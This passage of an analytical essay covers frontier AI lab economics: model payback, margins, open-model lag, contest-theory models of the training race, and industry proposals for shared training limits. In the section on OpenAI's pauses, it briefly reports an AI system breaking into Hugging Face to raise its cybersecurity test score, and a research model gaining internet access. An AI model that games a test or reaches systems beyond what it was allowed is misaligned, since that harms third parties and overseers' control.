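The choice of which research to count matters more. Epoch left out the earlier reasoning models that taught OpenAI how to build GPT-5, but it also charged GPT-5 for work that will help later models. Because spending is growing, the research that helps later models costs more than the earlier research that helped GPT-5, so the two errors don't fully cancel. If half of each period's research benefits the next model and spending grows at Epoch's rate of 2.3 times a year, GPT-5 should be charged for half of its own $5.3 billion and half of the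 roughly $4 billion spent in the four months before. The total is $4.7 billion, still more than twice what the bundle earned.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give different figures for both sides of the comparison. Research and development cost about $19 billion, compared with Epoch's $15 billion. The gross margin was 43% instead of 33%, probably because the accounts record some of the computing for free users outside the cost of revenue. With these figures, the bundle earned $2.6 billion against $6.7 billion in development costs, so m is again about 0.4.

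OpenAI's gross profit was low in large part because free users took 40% to 50% of its inference computing. If serving them had cost nothing, gross profit would have been about $4 billion, which is closer to the development cost but still below it.

More time as OpenAI's flagship would also have helped the models earn back their cost. Epoch calculated that GPT-5.2 added about $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, but OpenAI had spent at least two more months of its research budget to make it. GPT-5.2 and the earlier models in the bundle had together earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in research spending. Epoch thought another three months might bring them to break-even, but OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 as its flagship on March 5, 2026.

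Epoch judged it "very possible" that AI models would become profitable, and did not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and persuade investors to fund the next one, which may earn far more. ChatGPT had close to a billion users out of about six billion people online. Advertising to its free users might bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year, which would offset the bundle's largest unpaid cost. Epoch also expected inference to get cheaper, and thought labs could profit despite competition if only a few remained or if each found its own niche, as Anthropic had with coding.

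### What the higher margins of 2026 change

Margins have since risen, at least at Anthropic. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference went from 38% to over 70% while its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $44 billion, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). The prospectus later showed 85% for the first half of 2026. If the GPT-5 bundle had earned 85% on the same sales, its gross profit would have been $5.1 billion, almost exactly what Epoch estimated it cost to develop. A higher margin can therefore turn a clear loss into break-even even if the model lasts no longer.

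An August 2026 analysis in the economist Brad DeLong's newsletter gives several reasons for the increase. New chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation and cost only about 70% more to own and run. Better software has raised output on the same hardware more than tenfold. Coding agents constantly reread the same material, and a lab can store the results of processing it and reuse them cheaply. Customers have also been moving to more expensive models.

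Epoch had published no newer payback study by late November 2026, but the two companies' accounts contain enough data for a cruder estimate. Dividing a period's gross profit by the same period's research spending understates m while spending is growing, because the lab had smaller budgets when it developed the models it now sells. Dividing by research spending from a year before overstates m, because some of the gross profit comes from newer models that the lab has paid for since. The true average should lie between the two results.

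| Gross profit divided by research spending | Research in the same period | Research a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 1.4 | at least 6 |

OpenAI's range contains Epoch's 0.4 and lies entirely below 1. Anthropic's spending grew so fast that the top of its range is of little use, but the bottom is above 1. Anthropic's gross profit is calculated without subtracting commissions to partners and probably some of the cost of free use. Subtracting all of its sales, marketing and administrative costs as well lowers the bottom of the range to 0.9. Since this test is biased against Anthropic, its models taken together have probably been earning back their cost.

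OpenAI's gross profit probably doesn't cover its research spending yet. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Gross profit could have covered research that quarter only if marketing and administration had cost more than revenue, and in 2025 they cost about half as much as revenue.

A company's average margin can also look healthy while its flagship model loses money, because its cheaper models are profitable. FutureSearch, a research company, had predicted that margins on language models would stay above 50% through 2025. It later found that the average across all models had done so but that margins on frontier models had not. The average rose because customers shifted towards older, cheaper models and because of deals with large companies. DeLong's newsletter describes the opposite shift at Anthropic. If both are right, whether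 a model earns back its cost before rivals overtake it depends on the lab and perhaps on the year.

### How long a model stays ahead

Labs now replace their models every two or three months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that the average time between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases fell from 213 days to 120 during the shift to reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and then to 51 in the current period, when models work as agents.

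Release dates collected by Epoch AI give slightly longer intervals when counting only each company's main line of models. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship every 65 days on average. Anthropic's Opus models came 82 days apart between May 2025 and April 2026. Claude Fable 5 followed in June, and Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1 after 84 days.

Rivals' releases are a better sign of how long a lead lasts than a lab's own releases, because a lab may choose to replace a model that is still selling well. The table shows how soon a competitor's general-purpose model scored higher than each leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The table leaves out coding versions such as GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6 and which scored 0.6 points higher.

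| Model | Released | Competitor that scored higher | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

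The margins were between 0.3 and 3.5 points, while the uncertainty range for a single model is around ten points wide, so it is more accurate to say that three companies were level for most of this period than that the lead changed hands five times. Being level is nearly as bad as being behind for earning back a model's cost, because customers can get much the same ability from two other suppliers. It is less bad if those suppliers have similar costs and don't want to start a price war.

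A lab also loses time between training a model and selling it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they allow up to 114 days between training and release for Claude Fable 5. During this gap, the lab has already spent most of the money, and its competitors keep working.

### How far behind the open models are

Once an open-weight model matches a frontier model, any company with chips can sell the same ability for little more than the cost of running the model. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

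Epoch AI estimated how far the best open model lagged behind closed models on each day from January to May 2026. It counted the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and the average was four months. The average rises to six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

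*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used 17 tests. For each score, such as 40% or 45%, it measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves and measured how long open models took to catch the first closed models of each period. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, based on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

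| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Combined index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Agent tests, against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |
| Raschka, December | Best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
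| Raschka, December | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo | 6 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes two later results on narrower skills, and both fall in the middle. They are six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture being assembled.

The sources disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues found that the catching-up time has roughly halved with each new kind of model. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects favours open models, estimates that the gap is steady at about six months. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ordinary work. Even the private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because the testers often ran open models through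 outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the original. Cloutier and colleagues also found that benchmarks didn't match their experience. They preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests the lag could also widen to nine months because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a better model's outputs.

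Whether any of these lags is long enough for a lab to earn back its costs depends on the lab's margin. The GPT-5 bundle earned about $0.5 billion a month, so at that rate it needed ten months to repay $5 billion, as long as the longest estimate in the table. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.3 billion of gross profit a month and spent $9.7 billion on research. At that rate, it needed a little over four months to earn back half a year's research spending, so it would do so before an open model arrived six months later.

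### Falling prices

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost to customers of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. That is near the bottom of Epoch's earlier range of 9 to 900 times a year, but faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

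Suppose a lab has to cut a model's price by 47% every quarter to keep up with rivals, and customers use it as much as before. If the model's revenue is $1 billion in its first quarter, it will be $530 million in the second and $281 million in the third. Its lifetime revenue would be about $2.1 billion, which is what it would bring in over a little more than six months at its opening price. To keep revenue level, customers would have to use the model 1.9 times as much each quarter as in the quarter before.

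Labs avoid price cuts by selling better models at the old price. That works only while customers want the improvement, and many can now make do with a weaker model. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, estimates that mid-tier models have 90% of the flagships' ability at a sixth of the cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) concludes that customers' total spending must keep rising for the labs to become profitable, however cheap each answer gets.

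### What customers do

Many companies have complained about what they spend on AI. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, cited by Axios, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance maker Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating."

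The spending data are less alarming for the labs. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and The Information ran the headline *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. PitchBook (2026) counts more than 1,000 customers with annual contracts above $1 million. Complaints about bills often come from companies that have started using the product heavily, so complaints can increase for a while as the business grows.

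Customers drop old models quickly (Cawley, 2026, *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*), but they don't all move to the best one. In August 2026 the analyst Kyle Chan shared a chart in which Fable, then Anthropic's most capable model, brought in only 11% of the company's revenue. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya took this to mean that the most expensive models would take a long time to earn back their cost, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026).

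If the chart is accurate, most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue must have come from new versions of its cheaper models, since more than 80% came from versions less than six months old. Labs use their largest models to help make the smaller ones, and profit on the smaller ones could still cover the cost of the whole family. Palihapitiya's reading would be right if a lab instead had to recover Fable's cost from Fable alone.

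Switching between labs is harder to observe. Customers switching to better models would explain part of Anthropic's slower third quarter, but Mowshowitz lists other possible causes: users disliked several Opus releases, some objected to Fable's terms on keeping customers' data, and business use may dip every summer.

American companies have also begun to make serious use of Chinese open models. Cloutier and colleagues write that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams,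 2026), a study for a Washington policy institute, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro attracts customers with its lower price. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a 2026 LessWrong post, compares the roughly $3.50 per million output tokens that independent hosts charge for it with the $12 to $25 charged for the leading labs' flagships, and treats the difference as proof that the labs earn a large margin. A commenter replied that the flagships are probably many times larger and so cost far more to run, which would make the true margin smaller than the prices suggest.

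So far, cheaper models have taken a much larger share of usage than of revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That figure leaves out hosting companies like Fireworks, but it suggests that matching a model's test scores is much easier than taking its revenue.

### Which figures would settle the matter

A lab could show whether each model earned back its cost using records it must already have. It would list the model's monthly gross profit, after subtracting the cost of serving free users, alongside its development cost, and state how it divided shared research costs among models.

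The months after a successor arrives would be the most informative. Epoch's method stops counting on that day, which treats everything customers spend afterwards as earned by the new model. Suppose instead that GPT-5's gross profit had stayed at $0.5 billion a month for four months and then halved every H months. Using the same sum as for a lab that stops training,

total = 2 + 0.5 × H ÷ ln 2 billion dollars,

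which reaches $5 billion when H is about 4.2 months. A slower decline would mean that GPT-5 paid for itself, and a faster one that it didn't.

Anthropic's disclosures are the closest thing to real data on how fast a model's revenue falls. They imply that revenue from its older models fell by at least 29% in half a year, a rate that would halve it in about twelve months or less. The halving time could be ten months or two, and the break-even point lies between them, so the disclosures don't show whether a model earns back its cost. Monthly figures would narrow that range and show whether customers moved to Anthropic's next model or to a rival's.

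## Why a lab cannot easily cut its training while rivals continue

A lab that learned its last model had not earned back its cost might still be right to train another. Its sales next year will depend on how its models compare with its rivals', so its return on training also depends on how much its rivals spend. Amodei expects the competition to settle with three or four profitable labs. Zitron thinks the labs will have to keep spending on training however little they earn. Economists have long studied races like this, and their models differ on how much companies spend and how badly a company does if it falls behind.

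### Competing for a share of the market

The simplest model works like a raffle. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), the economist Gordon Tullock let each rival's chance of winning a prize equal its share of all the money that the rivals spend. A lab that spends x while the others spend Y in total can expect a profit of

V × x/(x + Y) − x,

where V is the value of the prize. One more dollar of spending raises the first term by VY/(x + Y)², and the lab should keep spending until that gain falls to one dollar. If n equal rivals all do this, Y is (n − 1)x, and each of them spends

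x = (n − 1)V/n².

Two rivals competing for a $100 billion prize each spend $25 billion, or half the prize in total. Four rivals each spend $18.75 billion, or three quarters of the prize in total. If the prize doubles, each rival spends twice as much but is no more likely to win.

The next table shows what one of two labs can expect to earn if either of them halves its budget.

| Lab's expected profit, $ billion | Rival spends 25 | Rival spends 12.5 |
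|---|---|---|
| Lab spends 25 | 25 | 41.7 |
| Lab spends 12.5 | 20.8 | 37.5 |

The lab earns more by spending 25 whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if each spent 12.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs.

In this version, a lab that cuts training alone loses only about a sixth of its expected profit. A real lab's loss would depend on how strongly customers prefer the better model.

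The AI market also has no single winner, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell billions of dollars of access every quarter. The formula still works if we read it as describing market shares. Economists often assume that a supplier's share grows exponentially with the quality of its product. Amodei says that quality grows roughly with the logarithm of the computing that goes into a model. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so each lab's share is proportional to its spending raised to some power r. The prize V is then the gross profit of the whole market, and r measures how sharply customers react to differences between models. Each lab now spends r times as much as in Tullock's raffle, where r is 1.

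Suppose r is 2 and two labs compete for $100 billion. Each spends $50 billion, so together they spend as much as they can win. A lab that halves its budget to $25 billion keeps only a fifth of the market, or $20 billion, and loses $5 billion that it could have avoided losing by leaving. When customers care a lot about having the best model, cutting back partly can be worse than either keeping up or quitting.

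Nobody has measured r for AI models, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in a quarter when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, which suggests that customers react slowly. But revenue from its older models was falling fast enough to halve within about a year.

Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research spending in the first half of 2026 was about 70% of its gross profit, roughly what the raffle formula gives for three or four rivals. OpenAI's research cost more than three times its gross profit in 2025. No lab could sustain that to win a share of the present market, so OpenAI must have been spending for a much larger future one. V is therefore a forecast, and if a lab's rivals expect a huge market and set their budgets accordingly, the lab has to match those budgets even if its own forecast is lower.

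### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971) describes a nastier race, in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing. If one person has bid 50 cents and another 60, the first can quit and lose 50 cents, or bid 70 and perhaps win 30. The other bidder then faces the same choice, and the same reasoning holds past a dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's $1.00 loses 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. Shubik wrote that the auctioneer commonly collected three to five dollars in total.

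Each step makes sense because the earlier bids are gone whatever happens. A bidder compares only the next raise with the chance that it ends the auction:

raise if p × V > cost of the raise,

where p is the probability that the rival then gives up. With a dollar at stake and a 10-cent raise, a 10% chance is enough.

The rule explains why a lab that has fallen behind may spend more. If the market is worth $100 billion and the next model costs $5 billion, a 5% chance that the rival drops out would justify the spending. But labs raise their bids in large steps. If each generation costs three times as much as the one before, the required chance rises from 5% to 15% to 45%, and the next model after that would cost more than the whole prize. The race should therefore end sooner than Shubik's auction, unless the expected prize grows just as fast as the costs. The expected prize in AI has grown fast,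 and investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

The labs' competition also differs from the auction because the loser still earns revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while selling less than Anthropic. A lab that loses the lead can also try again with its next model about two months later, whereas the auction is held once for a single prize.

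The race would become much more like the auction if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, because the first lab to get there might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan and its defense against losing to rivals. His wording is blunter than a prospectus would normally be, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also found that the company ties its success in large part to building the best frontier models.

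Automated research also makes cutting back more harmful to a lab's progress. By Tadepalli's formula for research progress, a lab that halves its research computing but keeps its researchers loses about 27% of its progress. If the researchers are AI systems running on the same chips, halving the chips also halves the labor, and the lab loses half its progress. Most labs are somewhere in between. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

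Automation is much less certain to produce a permanent winner. Rivals are automating their research too, and they can learn from a leader's published models and departing staff. So far the gaps between labs have stayed small while AI has taken over more of the work. But if a lab's managers believe that one lab can gain a decisive lead, they will spend as if only one can win, even if that belief is wrong.

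### Why a larger market may still have room for only a few labs

The economist John Sutton asked in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a few companies dominate some industries no matter how large the market becomes. If a company only has to pay for a factory to enter, a market ten times as large has room for many more companies. But if companies can win customers by spending on quality or advertising, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so they all spend more and the cost of staying in the business rises with sales. Sutton called these sunk costs "endogenous" because their size depends on competition between the companies.

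He compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. In plain goods such as salt and sugar, larger countries tended to have less concentrated industries. In heavily advertised goods such as breakfast cereal, a few companies had most of the market in large countries as well as small ones.

The market-share formula gives a rough version of Sutton's result. Together, n labs spend r(n − 1)/n of the market's gross profit on research. The table shows that share for three values of r.

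| Number of labs | r = 1 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 113% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 120% |

Above 100%, the labs lose money as a group, and at least one eventually has to leave. If r is 1.5, three labs can break even but four can't. This limit doesn't depend on V, so it is the same for a market of $100 billion or $1 trillion. More demand for AI would raise every lab's research spending without allowing another lab to break even.

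This supports parts of both Amodei's view and Zitron's. Amodei's four labs can make a profit only if r is below about 1.33, which is possible. Their research spending would then grow only as fast as the market, as he predicts. But they would keep spending most of their gross profit on research as long as they stayed in business, so training would be the recurring cost that Zitron describes.

Sutton's limit also assumes that companies leave when they lose money. But Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI with money from their other businesses for years. The four largest buyers of data centers planned to spend $610 billion to $665 billion in 2026, and analysts projected that the cash left over at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion (Dubach, 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race*). If several such companies keep competing for strategic reasons, fewer independent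 labs can make a profit than the table suggests.

### What leaders say about spending too much

Executives often say they would rather spend too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was "definitely" possible, but Meta went on to spend $72 billion. Dubach, who collected these remarks, thinks they make sense as game theory. A company that slows down is betting that AI will matter less than its competitors believe, and few boards want to make that bet.

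Amodei worries about going bankrupt from buying too much computing. He told Patel that a breakthrough arriving one year late could be enough to cause that.

A standard rule for ordering stock before knowing demand helps to compare these attitudes. Suppose a lab has a gross margin of 60%, so each dollar of computing supports $2.50 of sales. Ordering a dollar too little loses the lab $1.50 in profit, while ordering a dollar too much wastes $1. The best order is the amount that demand has a 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%, chance of falling below. This percentage always equals the gross margin. Anthropic's margin is 85%, so under this rule the company would order enough to meet all but the highest 15% of its demand forecasts.

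Amodei said he plans around the 10th percentile, which is far more cautious. The rule treats every excess dollar as an ordinary loss, but a large enough excess would end a lab that has no other business. Mills notes a further danger from the prospectus, which is that if Anthropic fails to meet some obligations, it could trigger defaults on others and lose access to the computing it needs to earn the money back. Alphabet can follow or exceed the rule because its advertising business would survive the mistake.

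Being cautious about buying computing capacity is expensive too. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs, and its short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 were expensive.

Dubach's warning comes from the telecom boom of the 1990s. Companies such as WorldCom raced to lay fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Given that forecast, it was rational for each company to keep up with the others. By 2001 only 5% of the installed capacity was in use. Traffic eventually filled the cables, but only after many of the companies that laid them had gone bankrupt. A lab that justifies its budget by pointing to its rivals' budgets could be in the same position.

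### Labs that left the race, and labs that follow it

Several smaller developers have already given up competing on training. Inflection AI, which had raised more than $1 billion and ran the chatbot Pi, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to selling software to businesses. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, a start-up building AI agents for office work. Adept said that continuing would have meant focusing on raising money for models instead of on its product. The founders of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, left for Google in August 2024, and the company moved from training its own large models to adapting open ones.

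These cases are weak evidence of how fast a leading lab would lose customers. Inflection and Adept had very little revenue to lose. Character.AI kept a large audience and its revenue continued to grow, reaching tens of millions of dollars a year in 2025, probably because people who want to talk to a favorite character don't much care whether the model behind it is the best available. Cohere kept training models but concentrated on smaller ones that businesses can run on their own machines. Its annual sales rate passed $100 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's $13 billion.

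The exits show that leaving the race can be cheaper than leaving the dollar auction. Microsoft and Google paid to license the technology of the companies whose staff they hired, and investors in Inflection and Character.AI got their money back. Such an exit requires a larger company that is still competing and wants the staff. A lab as big as Anthropic or OpenAI would have few possible buyers, and it would still owe its suppliers for computing.

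A lab could also stay in the market and let others pay for the expensive discoveries. Suppose four labs each spend $18.75 billion to compete for $100 billion when r is 1, and each expects a profit of $6.25 billion. If one of them cuts its budget to $2 billion and nothing else changes, its share falls to 3.4% and its profit to $1.4 billion. But if copying the others' methods makes each dollar it spends three times as effective, its share is 9.6% and its profit is $7.6 billion, more than the $6.25 billion it expected before the cut.

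Copying seems to save far more than that. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and the best open models are only a few months behind. The problem is the price followers can charge. If the lab in the example earned only a third as much profit on each customer as the leaders do, its profit would drop from $7.6 billion to $1.2 billion. China's leading AI companies take in about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that followers have to charge much less. And if every lab waited for the others to make the discoveries, there would be little to copy.

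### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training on its own for short periods. In the summer of 2026, an AI system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios, and later told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

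Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They gave no figure, but an upper limit can be estimated. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. If 62% of that went to research, as it did in the company's 2025 payments to Microsoft, research computing cost about $85 million a day. The eleven-day pause would then have cost a little over $0.9 billion if every research chip had sat idle. The real cost must have been much lower, since the pause covered only the most capable models.

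The lost time may have mattered more. The pause lasted eleven days, about a sixth of the average gap between OpenAI's flagship releases, and two of the leading models in early 2026 held their lead for only 14 days. OpenAI still had to pay for its computing during the pause, so it saved very little money while delaying the work that computing was for. Third-quarter revenue can't show whether customers noticed, because the quarter ended the day before the pause did.

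Anthropic has said it won't stop training alone. Kaplan said in early 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic was explaining a new safety policy that constrained it less than the old one. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify this. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company regardless of what other labs do, but it thinks the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry.

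The contest model predicts this for two labs that each prefer joint restraint but earn less if they hold back alone. A lab that did not want to slow down would say the same thing. One test of whether a lab meant it would be whether it accepted an agreement once its rivals did.

### The proposals for common limits

The idea of a joint slowdown gained support quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed for one, Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for regulating the industry's speed. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips would be less urgently needed in a slowdown,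 had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

The plan became more specific in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Labs would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30 Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 and published the company's own figures. He said he was eager to work on shared measures but doubted that this one would be enough.

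The labs propose these limits for safety, but they would also benefit financially. In the two-lab table, an agreement to halve spending raises each lab's expected profit from $25 billion to $37.5 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, took this view of Amodei's proposal and observed that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The labs' interest in lower costs doesn't make their safety argument wrong, but it does make their support for limits weak evidence of how dangerous they think their models are.

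Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from raising profits this way. According to Lawfare, uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Government involvement would help, which may be one reason the employees' statement addressed Washington.

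Labs would also be tempted to cheat on an agreement. In the table, a lab that secretly went back to spending $25 billion while its rival kept to $12.5 billion would raise its profit from $37.5 billion to $41.7 billion. Pachocki's measure would be hard to check. OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training, and Anthropic uses its own, so the two labs' scores can't be compared. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who work inside the labs.

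An agreement to cut spending would be weaker still if it left out a competitor. Suppose three labs compete for $100 billion with r at 1, and each spends $22.2 billion and expects to earn $11.1 billion. Two of them agree to halve their budgets, and the third responds by raising its own slightly, to $24.9 billion. The two then earn about $12.5 billion each, only slightly more than before, while the third earns $27.9 billion. If customers reacted more sharply to quality, the two that agreed could end up worse off. This is why American labs worry about an agreement that leaves out Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Washington and Beijing did not take up Amodei's proposal in September.

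### Whether limits would lower spending or move it

A limit on perplexity would restrict one stage of training. OpenAI's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, which means the models were about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if they were choosing between that many equally likely options. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the capability index he uses and GPT-4o scores 127.

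A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects labs to do that and warned that it "may be a more dangerous path." The limit would not affect most of the budget in any case, because final training runs are a small part of it and labs would still want to run experiments.

Navies had this problem a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships, and the major powers largely stopped building them. But it didn't limit cruiser numbers, so the powers competed in building cruisers until another treaty covered those in 1930. The first treaty saved money on battleships, but it also shows that limiting one kind of spending makes the nearest substitute more attractive.

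Labs could also spend the money on serving customers. The lab in the forecasting example tripled its profit when strong demand led it to move $20 million of computing from research to customers. If an agreement forced the same cut in research and enough customers were waiting, the lab would gain just as much, and its computing bill would not change. This would probably happen at first, because the labs have been short of capacity. Even if demand were weaker, their long contracts would keep the total bill from falling quickly.

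A limit on all research computing would be harder to get around than a limit on pretraining loss. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing, and said it would expect the figures to change if the labs coordinated. But research is becoming harder to separate from customer use, because the agents that write code for customers run on the same chips as those that write the lab's own training code. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on.

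If labs accepted effective limits, g would fall towards 1. Under the payback rule, Anthropic, whose m was probably above 1 in the first half of 2026, could expect steady profits. OpenAI would keep losing money at its 2025 m of about 0.4, even if its development costs never rose again. The limits might raise m for both companies, because models would earn for longer if no rival could release a much better one. Developers of open-weight models would also have more time to catch up, and if they did not accept the limits, they could overtake both.

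## How Amazon's early losses worked

A lab that cuts back on training while its rivals continue risks losing customers to them. Amazon, which defenders of loss-making companies often cite, cut its spending sharply in 2001, and its sales still grew. Jeff Bezos founded the company in 1994 and began selling books online a year later. It had lost about $3 billion by the end of 2002, and Lee puts its 2025 profit at $77 billion. Not Boring's essay *Bad Analogies* says people use this story of early losses and later profits to "justify all manner of sins" in a business.

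### Eight years of figures

Bezos told shareholders in his 1997 letter that Amazon would put growth first for the time being. If he had to choose, he would take future cash over good-looking accounts. The table covers the years that followed, using Amazon's annual report for 1999 (Amazon, 2000), its *2001 Annual Report* and its report for 2003. The accumulated deficit is the company's total losses minus its total profits since it began.

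| $ million | Revenue | Gross margin | Net result | Operating cash flow | Accumulated deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 16 | 22.0% | −6 | – | 6 |
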